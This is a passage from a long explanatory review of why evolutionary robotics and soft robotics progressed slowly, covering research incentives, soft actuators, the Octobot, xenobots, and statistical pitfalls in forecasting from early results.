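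Nelson and colleagues thought the best work evolved controllers for the hardest tasks with the least built-in knowledge. They wrote that halving the computing time needed to evolve a light-seeking robot "would not be considered a real advancement". This standard encouraged originality, but it gave researchers little reason to return to an old task and check whether their methods were getting better at it.

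### Missing comparisons and missing failures

Without common tests, researchers had no general way to compare one group's controllers with another's. Some papers did include comparisons with human work. In 2004 Sonia Chernova and Manuela Veloso evolved a gait for Sony's robot dog that was 20 per cent faster than the best hand-tuned one, and the Lego robot did its job slightly faster than it did with a hand-written program. Both were real successes, but on narrow problems; the gait, for example, had only 12 numbers to adjust.

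Sofge, Potter and colleagues (2007) were much less impressed by the field as a whole. In *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics*, they wrote that evolved controllers were often very simple and that a carefully hand-coded program could easily do better. They were researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory who evolved controllers themselves and were optimistic about the method despite these criticisms.

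In 2021, Hasselmann and colleagues found that the most advanced evolutionary methods had no real advantage on physical swarms. Researchers had worked on those refinements for years, but without a common test they could not tell whether the refinements helped outside simulation.

Failures were even harder to find. Researchers talked informally about failing to evolve bodies and controllers at scale, but Cheney and colleagues presumed that they rarely published these failures because the field gave them no incentive to do so. Nelson and colleagues had written earlier that most failed attempts to produce a working controller had probably never been published.

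Suppose ten laboratories try to evolve a more complicated robot and two succeed. If only those two publish, readers see two successes in two attempts, although the true rate is one in five. An eleventh laboratory may then spend a year on an approach that has already failed eight times. Unpublished failures can therefore make a field look more successful than it is and also slow it down.

Nobody knows how often failures went unreported, because unwritten papers can't be counted. Some failures were published. The survey includes a winged robot from 2002 that evolved a flapping motion but could not lift its own weight. Researchers also discussed the lack of progress openly. Nelson and colleagues wrote that no one had yet shown that the method could produce complex behaviour, and Matarić and Cliff had raised doubts in 1996. The reviews showed how little the robots had advanced, but someone who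 read only individual papers would mostly have seen successes.

### What counted as a result

Two anthropologists studied artificial-life researchers in the 1990s. Lars Risan's *Artificial Life: A Technoscience Leaving Modernity?* (1997) describes eight months in 1994 at the University of Sussex, where Harvey, Husbands and Cliff formed the core of the evolutionary robotics group. Harvey wrote the foreword and called the study "extremely fair and insightful".

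Risan found that a "result" at Sussex largely meant a machine that worked. A theory about minds or animals gained strength if it helped someone build such a machine, and people asked of a new robot whether it would "scale up". This is some evidence that a working robot could serve as an argument in itself. It also means that the researchers expected others to judge their approach by whether later machines did more advanced things.

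The artificial-life researchers Risan studied disagreed about whether building machines was enough. One, whom Risan calls Terrence, gave a talk complaining that most research in the field tried to build "amusing, overly complex systems". He wanted colleagues to start from a known problem in biology, test causes with the simplest possible experiments, and publish in biology journals. Others happily called their work "postmodern", meaning that they cared more about creating new things than about discovering truths about nature. The same person might defend either view depending on the occasion, and Risan suspected that his own questions had made the dispute seem more important than it was.

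Researchers valued simulations whose outcomes they could not predict, because an unexpected outcome seemed like a discovery rather than something they had built in. One student told Risan that when a conventional AI program works, its author also understands it, but when an artificial-life system works, "then the problem of understanding it starts". A laboratory that stopped once its system worked had a demonstration, but had not done the analysis from which others could have learned how to build on it.

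The other anthropologist, Stefan Helmreich, worked mainly at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, where researchers concentrated on software. According to *Scientists who need to get ALife*, a Times Higher Education review of his book, he argued that these researchers built their own culture's ideas about kinship, sex, race and economics into their digital worlds. The publisher's description of *Silicon Second Nature* also raises the question of whether such models are, as some claimed, another form of the real thing, which bears more directly on standards of evidence.

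Some researchers did talk that way. Kevin Kelly's report on the second Artificial Life conference in 1990, *perpetual novelty*, includes the claim "It is real life in an artificial medium." Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, writes that Ray presented his plan for Tierra at the 1994 conference alongside a plan to protect rainforest in Costa Rica. He saw the two plans as complementary ways to extend biological diversity.

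Describing programs as alive, rather than as models of life, may have lowered the standard of proof in artificial life, because researchers could treat running a program as a discovery without showing that it matched anything in nature. This matters less for robots, because anyone can see whether a robot crosses a room.

### Money and careers

Not all funders wanted the same thing. The US Office of Naval Research funded Sofge and colleagues, whose laboratory evolved controllers and sensor layouts for small simulated aircraft that had to fly through a forest to a target. Their practical test for the field was whether evolution reduced the total effort of programmers and designers, which a striking demonstration would not show. The European Union's Future and Emerging Technologies programme existed to support early and risky ideas, and it funded Swarm-bots, a project on small robots that could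 grip one another and move as a group. Such a programme could reasonably fund a working prototype. De Garis went furthest in designing a demonstration for outsiders, with his robot kitten.

Deep learning later drew some of the best-known researchers into company laboratories. Kenneth Stanley co-founded a start-up that Uber bought in 2016 and turned into its AI laboratory. Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman worked with him there, and all three later went to OpenAI. Others stayed at universities but changed their methods. Josh Bongard and Sam Kriegman, for example, worked on a walking robot designed with gradients. These moves came more than twenty years after Sims's creatures, so losing researchers to deep learning cannot explain why robots had stayed simple until then.

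The researchers who moved kept many of their old interests. At Uber, Stanley, Clune and Lehman helped develop Go-Explore, a learning method that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. The archive resembles the grid in MAP-Elites. Go-Explore beat earlier methods on video games in which rewards are rare, and taught a simulated robot arm to put objects on shelves. In 2022 Lehman, Stanley and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to mutate programs that built simulated walking robots, three years before AlphaEvolve applied a similar idea to algorithms.

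### The defence of the field as science

Many evolutionary roboticists were not trying to build products, so they would reject the charge that they failed as engineers. Silva and colleagues divide the field into research on biology and cognitive science and research on engineering. The 2015 review supports the first by citing the biologist John Maynard Smith, who wrote in 1992 that biologists had been able to study only one evolving system and could not wait for interstellar flight to provide another. Anyone looking for general laws of evolution would have to study artificial systems.

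A study from 2011 shows what this can achieve. Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller evolved simulated robots that collected food and could either keep the benefit or share it with their group. They used the robots to test Hamilton's rule, which predicts that a costly act of helping will spread when

*r* × *b* > *c*

*c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to those helped, and *r* is how closely they are related. Between full siblings *r* is 0.5, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. The team could set all three values exactly and repeat hundreds of generations of evolution under each combination, which biologists cannot do with animals. Sharing evolved under the conditions the rule predicts. More complicated robots would have made the experiment slower and its results harder to interpret.

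The 2015 review lists similar work on cooperation, communication and swarming, and notes that most of it appeared in leading biology journals. This part of the field succeeded by biologists' standards.

The defence does not apply to the field's engineering aims. Nelson and colleagues described the field's primary goal as the automatic creation of intelligent autonomous robots, and the Sussex group had forecast in 1992 that evolution would replace hand design. It is fair to judge researchers who made engineering forecasts by engineering results, even if they also had scientific aims.

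### Bad incentives or a hard problem

If poor incentives were the main cause, researchers with good benchmarks should have made faster progress against the same technical obstacles. There is no clean test of this, but a few cases come close.

The most encouraging example comes from driverless vehicles. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could drive itself along a desert course of about 140 miles. The best entrant travelled just over seven miles. When DARPA repeated the contest in 2005, five vehicles finished a course of similar length. The first failure was public, and it showed the teams exactly what they had to improve. But the contest also attracted large teams and a lot of money, and the vehicles were designed by people rather than evolved. The contests are therefore good evidence that public tests can speed up robotics, but weaker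 evidence that such tests would have rescued evolutionary robotics.

A closer comparison is with researchers who tried to make robots learn without evolution. Nelson and colleagues wrote that these researchers had generally met the same obstacle of how to guide learning without building in a known solution. This suggests that the problem itself was hard. Reinforcement learning later overcame much of the difficulty for walking robots, but shared benchmarks, faster simulators and better training methods all arrived within a few years of one another, so their effects are hard to separate.

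The joint evolution of bodies and controllers offers the most direct test of this explanation, because researchers in that area gained a shared benchmark, Evolution Gym, in 2021. Comparisons have since become easier and failures more visible, and Mertan and Cheney could publish a paper whose title states that such methods consistently fail. Yet five years after the benchmark appeared, Newatia and colleagues found that joint searches still often did worse than simply training a controller for the standard body.

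## Why soft robots spread slowly

Soft robots spread slowly mainly for physical reasons. Silicone bends safely around people and fragile objects, but a silicone machine is hard to power and to position accurately. The weaknesses of evolutionary search cannot explain the slow spread, because engineers design most soft robots by hand. A few groups did use evolution to design soft bodies and then built the results, first in foam and later in living frog cells.

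### What soft bodies promised

Safe contact has the simplest physical basis. Suppose an arm of mass *m* hits something at speed *v*, and the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*. The arm stops when the spring has absorbed its kinetic energy, so ½*mv*² = ½*kx*², where *x* is the distance the spring is compressed. The peak force is then

*F* = *kx* = *v*√(*km*)

A one-kilogram arm moving at one metre per second hits with a force of 100 newtons if the stiffness *k* is 10,000 newtons per metre, but 10 newtons if *k* is 100.

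A soft body can also do part of the controller's work. The controller of a rigid gripper has to locate an object and calculate where to place the fingers, while a soft gripper can close around the object and its fingers bend to fit. According to ASME's *Seven Big Advances in Soft Robotic Grippers*, this makes soft grippers very fast with irregular items, because they don't have to calculate a precise approach to each one.

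The most ambitious early programme was DARPA's, which in 2007 asked for "ChemBots" that could enter a building under a door or through a crack. UPI (2007) reported that the robots also had to be large enough to carry a useful load. According to notes from a Stanford laboratory, teams had at most two years to reach the first milestone. A robot the size of a softball, ten centimetres across, had to travel five metres at 25 centimetres a minute and shrink its largest dimension tenfold. It also had 15 seconds to pass through a one-centimetre opening of any shape and regain its original form.

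DARPA awarded contracts for soft robots in 2008. Washington Technology's *IRobot to develop agile robots for military missions* (2008) reported that iRobot would lead a team from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that the intended uses included search and rescue. Tufts University received $3.3 million, and Tufts Now's *Tufts to Develop Morphing "Chemical Robots"* (2008) promised machines that would squeeze into one-centimetre spaces, grow back to ten times that size and eventually biodegrade.

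A robot from George Whitesides's laboratory at Harvard shows roughly what was possible a few years later. Harvard Magazine's *Whitesides lab models "soft" robots after squid and starfish* describes a five-inch machine that wriggled under a sheet of glass three-quarters of an inch above the floor. That gap is almost twice as high as the one in the milestone. The robot was also already flat, so it didn't have to shrink its largest dimension, and a tube supplied its air from outside.

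The search-and-rescue forecast has not come true either. *Soft Robotics for Search and Rescue* (2025) still predicts that soft robots will reach places rigid ones cannot, but it rates rigid robots higher for strength, efficiency and reliability. Soft robots often struggle with heavy lifting and with long periods on abrasive surfaces, and rescue work in a collapsed building requires both.

*Design, Control, and Applications of a Soft Robotic Arm* (2020) went much further than earlier forecasts, stating that strong artificial intelligence was "likely to result from the development of soft robots". It gave no date, so the forecast cannot strictly have failed. But the large advances in AI since 2020 came from neural networks trained on text, images and code, and soft robots contributed almost nothing to them.

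### The physical limits

The compliance that makes a soft arm safe also makes it inaccurate. A load *F* moves an arm of stiffness *k* by *F*/*k*. In the example above, hanging 100 grams on the arm shifts the stiff version by a tenth of a millimetre and the soft version by a centimetre. *A Survey on Soft Robot Adaptability* lists low payload and inconsistent accuracy as limitations of soft robots. Calibration can reduce some of the errors, but the survey describes some limitations as intrinsic.

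The next problem is that actuators can be slow. A common type, the pneu-net, is a strip of silicone with air channels inside. When a pump fills the channels, the strip curls because only its top layer stretches. In the original design, the channels had to swell to about 20 times their initial volume for a full bend, and moving that much air takes time. Mosadegh, Polygerinos and colleagues (2014), in *Pneumatic Networks for Soft Robotics that Actuate Rapidly*, left gaps between the chambers so that their thin inner walls bulge and push against each other, which bends the strip with far less air.

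| Measure | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a full bend with a miniature compressor | 3.3 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Bend at a pressure of 72 kilopascals | 41° | 360° |
| Force at the tip at the same pressure | about 1 newton | about 1.4 newtons |
| Full bends before failure | about 126 on average | more than a million |

The redesign largely solved the problem of speed, but not strength. A force of 1.4 newtons can hold up about 140 grams. Four of the new actuators could play a tune on an electric piano, whose keys need 0.65 newtons. Raising the pressure increases the force until the silicone bursts. A stiffer silicone also increases the force, but it needs nearly eight times the pressure and is somewhat less soft.

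Durability improved even more than speed. The original actuators usually burst because air bubbles had left weak spots in the top wall, which stretched a great deal with every bend. The redesign stretches less, and Mosadegh and colleagues could not make it fail in a million cycles. A gripper that closes once a second would reach that number in about 12 days of continuous use, so the test does not prove that an actuator would last for years. The test also involved no sharp objects, which can disable a thin-walled inflated body by piercing it but do little harm to a steel arm.

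Soft robots that run on pressurised fluid typically get their energy from electrically powered pumps (Truby, 2021). The compressor used for the 0.13-second bend delivered about 11 litres of air a minute. A small robot cannot easily carry such equipment, so many soft robots are supplied through a tube. In 2014 Michael Tolley and colleagues at Harvard built a soft walker that carried its own compressors, valves and battery, but it had to be 65 centimetres long to carry them.

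Shape is hard to measure too, because a silicone finger has no joints to hold angle sensors. Air pressure could indicate the bend instead, but in the original pneu-net the pressure hardly changes beyond a certain point while the finger keeps curling. In the redesign, pressure rises nearly linearly with volume, which makes the bend easier to predict. The prediction works best when the finger touches nothing, because an object in its way changes its shape at any given pressure.

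Simulating soft robots took a lot of computation because every part of a soft body can deform. In *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* (2019), Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab and colleagues simulated 6,561 robots, each made of at most eight soft blocks. Each test simulated four seconds and took about 32 seconds of processor time, because the simulator had to advance in steps of less than half a millisecond. This limit has since eased more than the others. Strgar and Kriegman, for example, used more than ten million soft bodies in one training run.

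### The Octobot

In 2016 a team at Harvard presented the Octobot, a silicone octopus less than two centimetres tall. Harvard SEAS's *The first autonomous, entirely soft robot* called it autonomous because it had no tube, battery or electronics. Earlier soft robots needed an outside supply or some rigid parts.

Scientific American's *Beyond Terminator* describes how the eight-armed robot worked. Researchers injected hydrogen peroxide into two reservoirs, each of which supplied four arms. Fuel from one reservoir flowed to a patch of platinum and broke down into water and oxygen, and the gas inflated four arms before escaping through vents. As that side used up its fuel, its pressure fell. Fuel from the other reservoir could then flow in, pinching off the first side and inflating the other four arms. The two sides kept alternating without outside control for up to eight minutes on one millilitre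 of fuel.

The Octobot therefore powered and timed its own movements, but it could not respond to its surroundings. Its sequence of movements was fixed, and its makers had not designed it for any task. The Harvard team called it a "proof of concept" and hoped to build a version that could crawl, swim and interact with its environment. Robert Shepherd, a materials engineer at Cornell University, said that researchers still had to work out how to reprogram such robots and make them react.

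### The 2021 critique

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers in the field. In 2021 Elliot Hawkes, Carmel Majidi and Michael Tolley published *Hard questions for soft robotics* in *Science Robotics*. Tolley had built the 65-centimetre walker and co-written a major review of soft robots in 2015. According to UC Santa Barbara's *How to Level Up Soft Robotics*, the three had noticed explosive growth in publications and wondered whether the field would last.

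Hawkes and colleagues proposed sorting studies into levels. Level 0 is "soft for soft's sake", in which researchers explore a new material or mechanism mainly because it is soft. Level 1 work improves the performance of soft devices or fills a gap in knowledge about them. Level 2 work is useful to engineering in general and may displace a conventional technology. By these definitions, the faster pneu-net would belong in Level 1, and a soft gripper that replaced a rigid one in a factory would belong in Level 2. They accepted that Level 0 studies had been necessary to define the field, but warned that the field would stagnate if it stayed at that level.

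This resembles the complaint that evolutionary roboticists published demonstrations without comparing them with anything. But soft roboticists could make such comparisons more easily, because force, speed and working life have standard units.

Later papers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Soft is Safe* (2025) states that better manufacturing has made soft robots easy to make, and that the field is advancing on par with rigid robotics. It cites progress in components and methods, such as sensors, actuators and models. The search-and-rescue review compares the abilities of whole robots and reaches a less favourable conclusion, which is more relevant to a buyer.

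Industrial automation has given soft robots one of their clearest commercial uses. This weakens another possible defence, that critics judge soft robots by the wrong standard. The 2020 paper on soft arms conceded that such arms could not match rigid ones in accuracy or efficiency, but argued that this might not matter because soft robots might not be meant for industrial automation.

### Where soft devices are used

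Whitesides co-founded Soft Robotics Inc. with the investor Carmichael Roberts. The company launched its air-powered gripper, later called mGrip, in 2015. Two years later, it attracted wide attention with a video of the gripper packing easily crushed marshmallow chicks and rabbits.

Handling food avoids most of the physical limits of soft robots. Factories already have compressed air, so the robot's air tube is not an obstacle. The items are light, small errors in position do no harm, and a worker can replace a worn finger. Soft fingers also have an advantage with objects that vary in shape, as food does.

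Even so, the company, one of the best known in the field, left the business. In August 2024 it sold its grippers to Schmalz, a German maker of vacuum grippers, for an undisclosed sum. The company, now called Oxipital AI, announced that it would concentrate on machine vision software for inspecting products (Oxipital AI, 2024). RoboticsTomorrow's *Schmalz Acquires the Flexible Gripping Product Assets from Soft Robotics Inc* (2024) reports that Schmalz took over the designs, patents and know-how to expand in food handling.

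Wearable robots have also reached the market. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared ReStore, a soft suit that helps people relearn to walk after a stroke. The suit needs to be soft only where it touches the body, so the parts around the leg are mostly fabric, while conventional motors at the waist pull the cables that move the foot.

Surgery has proved harder. The engineering magazine Create Digital quoted Whitesides saying soft robots could be "especially useful for tasks where you use fingers, like surgery". In 2017 surgeons in Italy reported using a soft robotic arm to hold the camera during bowel operations on cadavers. These operations tested whether the arm was flexible enough, but not whether it was reliable enough for living patients.

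### Evolved soft robots in foam and silicone

*Unshackling evolution* describes simulated creatures of up to 1,000 voxels made from four materials: two kinds of muscle that swelled in turn, a soft tissue, and a stiff tissue like bone. Over 1,000 generations, some evolved to inch along like caterpillars. Others pushed themselves with a large hind leg, jumped upright or flapped wing-like arms.

Adding a second and a third material made the creatures significantly faster, but adding a fourth made no clear difference. Nick Cheney, Hod Lipson and their colleagues hoped that more materials would lead to more sophisticated bodies and behaviour, and that faster computers would allow finer detail. But none of these creatures had sensors, and their only task was to travel far.

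The first evolved soft robot built outside a simulator could move only inside a pressure chamber. In 2012 Jonathan Hiller and Lipson cut the layers of an evolved design from two kinds of silicone foam and glued them together. The materials cost less than a dollar. When the researchers repeatedly changed the air pressure in the chamber, one foam swelled and shrank while the other did not, and the robot crept forward.

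A later silicone robot had its own air supply, and its computer-evolved shape changes worked as planned, but it was heavy, gripped the floor too well and pulsed in place without travelling. Kriegman and colleagues then made smaller, lighter blocks that a hand pump could inflate. They did not need evolution this time because they could simulate every possible arrangement. They built 108 bodies and tested the movement of nine.

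The two designs that travelled furthest in simulation also travelled furthest in reality, but in the opposite direction. The simulated robots used the inflating part to push themselves along, while the real ones used it to pull. The score counted distance in any direction, so it did not reflect the error. The team tried many friction settings and also divided each simulated block into 27 smaller ones, but nothing gave the right direction for all nine robots, even though each robot had at most eight blocks and only had to move. They suspected the friction model, which ignored how much of the robot touched the floor.

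### Xenobots

The next material was living cells. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) evolved bodies made of passive and contracting voxels, then built them from the skin and heart muscle cells of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. Most people know these reconfigurable organisms as xenobots.

The team ran evolution 100 times from different random starting designs. They first kept the designs that still moved well when the muscles contracted at random times, since nobody could control the timing of real heart cells. They then removed designs that were too hard to build, such as those with small gaps that growing tissue would close. Douglas Blackiston then shaped clumps of embryonic cells with fine forceps and a hot wire, and added the heart cells.

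At first, this process also failed because of the reality gap. The simulated creatures bounded, spending 47 per cent of each stride off the ground, but the real tissue was too heavy and slow to do this. After the team changed the constraints, one design transferred. They built six copies and tested them 27 times for ten minutes each. The copies tended to move in the predicted direction and, as in the simulation, travelled much less far when the team turned them upside down. This is good evidence that the evolved shape caused the movement, though only for one design.

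Tasks beyond locomotion transferred less well from simulation to real xenobots. In simulation, xenobots evolved a pouch and carried objects in it. The team built a real body with a similar hole, but it could not carry anything because it had no muscle. Real xenobots did push loose particles into piles, but only as a side effect of moving. The paper suggested that later versions might deliver drugs, clear plaque from arteries or digest toxic waste, but the experiments had not tested any of these uses.

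Brown (2021) reports in *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce* that xenobots placed among loose frog cells pushed them into clumps, some of which grew into new xenobots. These xenobots swam with cilia, tiny beating hairs, instead of muscle. Spherical parents could produce offspring, but reproduction usually stopped after that. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to test billions of shapes in simulation and found that a C-shaped parent gathered cells better. Real C-shaped parents produced several generations of offspring.

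Evolution had improved a new ability in a physical machine, which few other experiments in this history achieved. But people still had to supply the loose cells, and the offspring did not inherit the C shape that a person had carved. Blackiston later called the replication "a fragile process" that the experimenter had to adjust carefully.

*Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2023) includes the xenobot makers' reply to developmental biologists. The biologists had objected that the simplest xenobots were just animal caps, pieces of embryonic frog skin that researchers had known for decades could swim by themselves. Blackiston agreed, and compared the xenobots' movement to that of "windup toys". He considered the use of known tissues as building materials to be the advance. Sam Kriegman wrote that xenobots had no known way of coordinating movement with sensation. A model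 of blindly running motors could explain why one appeared to turn and examine an object.

*Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality* reports later experiments in which vibration made seven circling xenobots swim faster and straighter until the vibration stopped. The xenobots were responding to their environment, but not yet using a sense to achieve something.

Recent work on such machines has relied less on evolutionary design. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* describes moving clusters that assemble themselves from human airway cells. In *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) implanted young nerve cells in frog-skin biobots, without using evolutionary design for the bodies or the neural networks. The cells grew into active neurons, and the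 resulting "neurobots" moved in more complex ways than biobots without neurons. The neurobots lived for nine or ten days. Because each was wired differently, the team could not yet show that particular nerve signals caused particular movements.

### Stalled, or developing at a normal pace

Two swimming robots from 2026 show how much artificial muscles still need to improve. *3D-printed frog swims using artificial muscles powered by light* (McRae, 2026) describes a silicone frog that takes nearly two minutes to swim the length of a credit card, or less than a millimetre per second. *Chinese scientists build robot powered by frog muscle* (Xinhua, 2026) reports a manta-shaped robot that averages 2.7 centimetres per second, more than 30 times as fast, and carries up to five grams. It uses a piece of bullfrog leg muscle, which stayed responsive for at most 11 days. Both robots need someone to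 shine near-infrared light on them, and the manta does not yet have energy storage.

Slow progress of this kind is common with new materials. Researchers made the first high-performance carbon fibres around 1960, but the Boeing 787, the first large airliner built mostly of carbon-fibre composites, entered service only in 2011. Whether soft robotics is late by that standard depends on when the field began. *Perspective for soft robotics*, by Tauber, Desmulliez and colleagues, traces it to the 1960s and describes steady growth with a recent acceleration. On that dating, the field has produced few products in sixty years. If it began with the ChemBots programme instead, it is less than twenty years old and already has grippers in food factories.

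The technical record suggests that soft robotics developed slowly rather than stalled. The working life of an air-powered actuator rose from hundreds of cycles to more than a million, and simulation became thousands of times cheaper. But unlike carbon fibre, which competed with aluminium, a material whose properties changed little, soft robots competed with rigid robots that were gaining better cameras, force sensors and learned controllers. These improvements gave rigid robots some of the safety and tolerance for irregular objects that had been the main reasons to build soft ones.

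The 2025 survey on adaptability recommends combining soft and rigid parts according to the task. ReStore and factory arms with silicone fingers already do this. If engineers follow that advice, soft parts could become common in robots while entirely soft machines like the Octobot remain rare.

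## How early results became forecasts

Predicting an intelligent machine from a swimming creature requires assumptions beyond the result itself. A forecaster might assume that improvement will continue at the same rate, that more computing will bring more ability, that swimming is a step towards intelligence, or that the published creature is typical of what the method produces. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others are right, and most of the early forecasts relied on more than one.

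### Extending a curve

An exponential curve grows by the same percentage at every step. A logistic curve starts in the same way but slows as it approaches a ceiling. If both start at 1 with a growth rate of 0.5, and the ceiling is *K*, their values after *t* steps are

exponential = *e*^(0.5*t*)

logistic = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × *e*^(−0.5*t*))

| Step | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
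|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.34 |
| 8 | 54.6 | 54.3 | 51.8 |
| 12 | 403 | 388 | 288 |
| 20 | 22,026 | 6,878 | 957 |

At step 8, the curve with the lower ceiling is only 5 per cent below the exponential, but by step 20 the exponential is 23 times higher. A forecaster with eight steps of data would need measurements accurate to within a few per cent to tell them apart. Robot experiments are rarely that precise. When Mouret and colleagues tested simulated gaits on a real robot, the standard deviation of the distances was as large as their average.

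The early data are therefore almost no help in predicting whether or where progress will level off. Predicting that requires knowing what limits the process. In evolved robots, the limits included tasks with one good solution and bodies that stopped changing early in a run. Researchers discovered most of these limits only after the forecasts were made.

Few early forecasters made the mistake of directly extrapolating a trend in robot ability, because they had a trend line for computing power but none for robot ability.

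### Counting computing power as ability

John Koza based his forecast of more and better evolved inventions on a comparison of the five computer systems his group used between 1987 and 2002. The first four columns below come from Koza, who measures computing in petacycles (10¹⁵ processor cycles). The last two are calculated from them, assuming each system ran every day between the first and last year given.

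| System | Period | Petacycles per day | Human-competitive results | Results per year | Petacycles per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 0.00216 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 64-node Transtech | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.7 | 11 |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 12 | 2.4 | 67 |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 2 | 1 | about 1,200 |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 30 | 12 | 6 | about 1,800 |

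Computing power per day rose about 13,900-fold from the first system to the last, while the five systems produced 0, 2, 12, 2 and 12 results, in that order. The Pentium system was 68 times as fast as the Parsytec but produced the same number of results.

That comparison is unfair to Koza, since his group used the Parsytec for longer. The Pentium system produced about two and a half times as many results per year of use as the Parsytec. These rates are rough because the periods overlap and are given only in whole years, but even after a generous correction, output grew far more slowly than computing power. Each result on the last system took roughly 170 times as much computing as one on the second.

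Koza emphasized the quality of the results more than their number. He described a progression from toy problems to results unrelated to patents, then to results that matched the functions of twentieth-century patents, then twenty-first-century patents, and finally to new patentable inventions. If the later results were much harder, each would be expected to take more computer time. An earlier conference abstract, *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming*, describes this progression as "in synchrony with" five roughly tenfold increases in computer time. Koza's 2010 article calls the two "broadly correlated".

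The problems changed along with the computers. The group moved from discrete data to analogue circuits, and from judging circuits by their response to different frequencies to judging them over time. A group that buys a faster computer tends to try harder problems on it, and its software and experience also improve. Separating the effect of the computers from these other changes would require running the same problems with the same software on all five systems. The date of a patent is also a poor guide to how hard the invention is to reproduce.

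The last tenfold increase came closest to a controlled comparison. Koza's group kept the Pentium system but let one run continue for 28.8 days, compared with an earlier average of 3.4 days, and obtained the two inventions it later patented. This suggests that longer runs can help, but the evidence is one long run on one kind of problem.

Koza's group also wrote the eight criteria for a human-competitive result and applied them to its own work. The table lists successes but not the number of attempts. If a group solves one problem in five and a faster computer lets it try 60 problems instead of 10, its successes rise from 2 to 12, even though the method is no more likely to solve any given problem.

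Hugo de Garis had made a simpler version of the same inference when he measured his planned brain in neurons, and the roboticist Hans Moravec made a more careful one. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power of the human brain by scaling up from the retina. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about 3 per cent of that power. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with 3 per cent efficiency, and took the match as support for his scale. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so Moravec could have made a similar argument if Deep Blue had needed 0.3 or 30 per cent of a brain's power.

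### From the test to the goal

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so forecasters who want to predict it have to measure something else, and for a long time they used chess. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon, who hoped in 1949 that solving chess would "act as a wedge in attacking other problems" of greater significance. Computers did become the best chess players, but a program that searches chess positions can't do anything else.

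*The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this kind of reasoning to climbing Mount Everest as the first stage of a trip to the Moon. Climbing from sea level to the summit covers about 8.8 of the roughly 384,000 kilometres, or about 0.002 per cent of the distance, and climbing skill is no use for the rest.

The usual measure in evolutionary robotics, distance over flat ground, had a similar weakness. A robot can double its distance by pushing harder or slipping less, without sensing more or remembering anything. Distance was a reasonable measure for the first crawling machines, because a robot can't do much until it can move. It stopped being informative once robots could move, but many researchers kept using it.

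*Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* explains why observers so readily overestimate what machines can do. It distinguishes performance, what a system does on one task, from competence, what it can do in general. People who hear that a robot has performed a task assume that it has the competence of a person who could do the same. This assumption works fairly well for people, since someone who plays chess at grandmaster level can also explain a move, notice that a piece is missing and find the tournament hall. A machine built to play chess may have none of these other abilities.

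This error was easy to make with evolved creatures because they looked like animals. Some of Karl Sims's swimmers moved like water snakes, but a real snake also finds food, avoids predators and remembers places. The Khepera robot that drove smooth laps of a corridor could seem to be exploring, but its fitness function did not reward exploration.

Brooks adds that chess is a closed world, in which every possible piece and move is known in advance, so greater computing power could replace special knowledge. A road is an open world, where a car must cope with many rare events, such as blizzards, tumbleweeds and sheets of styrofoam. People handle these with general abilities unrelated to driving. Most evolved robots also operated in closed worlds, and more computing made them better adapted to those worlds.

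Someone who draws this distinction can still underestimate or overestimate a particular system's competence. In the same essay, Brooks writes that large language models "cannot reason at all", which is hard to reconcile with AlphaEvolve's mathematical discoveries.

### Reporting the best of many runs

Even a good measure can mislead if researchers publish only their best results. Suppose a method never improves. Each run produces a robot, and the robots' measured distances are normally distributed with a mean of 100 centimetres and a standard deviation of 20. As computers get cheaper, a laboratory can afford ten times as many runs every few years, and each time it publishes the best one.

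| Runs made | Average of all runs (cm) | Expected best run (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 131 |
| 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 165 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 177 |

The published distances rise by 77 per cent and look like steady progress when plotted against computing power. A field's record can also rise without any increase in computing, because only a longer distance replaces it. If ten laboratories each make one run a year, the record is about 131 centimetres after one year and 150 after ten.

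How much of this is an illusion depends on why the runs differ. If some runs really find better robots, the laboratory has a robot that travels 177 centimetres, and only the impression of a better method is false. If the differences come from luck during the test, the same robot will cover about 100 centimetres in a second test. If each source accounts for half the variance, it would cover about 139 centimetres.

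Publishing only the best runs can also hide how often a method fails. In Mertan and Cheney's experiments, MAP-Elites found a near-optimal body in 22 of 100 runs. A laboratory that made ten such runs and published the best one would report a near-optimal body about 92 per cent of the time. Its readers might conclude that the method usually works, even though it failed in 78 of the 100 runs.

Sims said openly that he had selected his published creatures this way. This is sensible for an animator, who needs only one good creature for a film, but a forecaster needs to know how often the method produces one and whether that rate falls as the task gets harder.

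### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence since the 1960s, objected to forecasting from early success. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the "first step fallacy". Calling an early result a first step assumes that a last step exists and that the same path leads to it. In Dreyfus's example, somebody who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing. A serious problem may lie ahead that the early success did not address.

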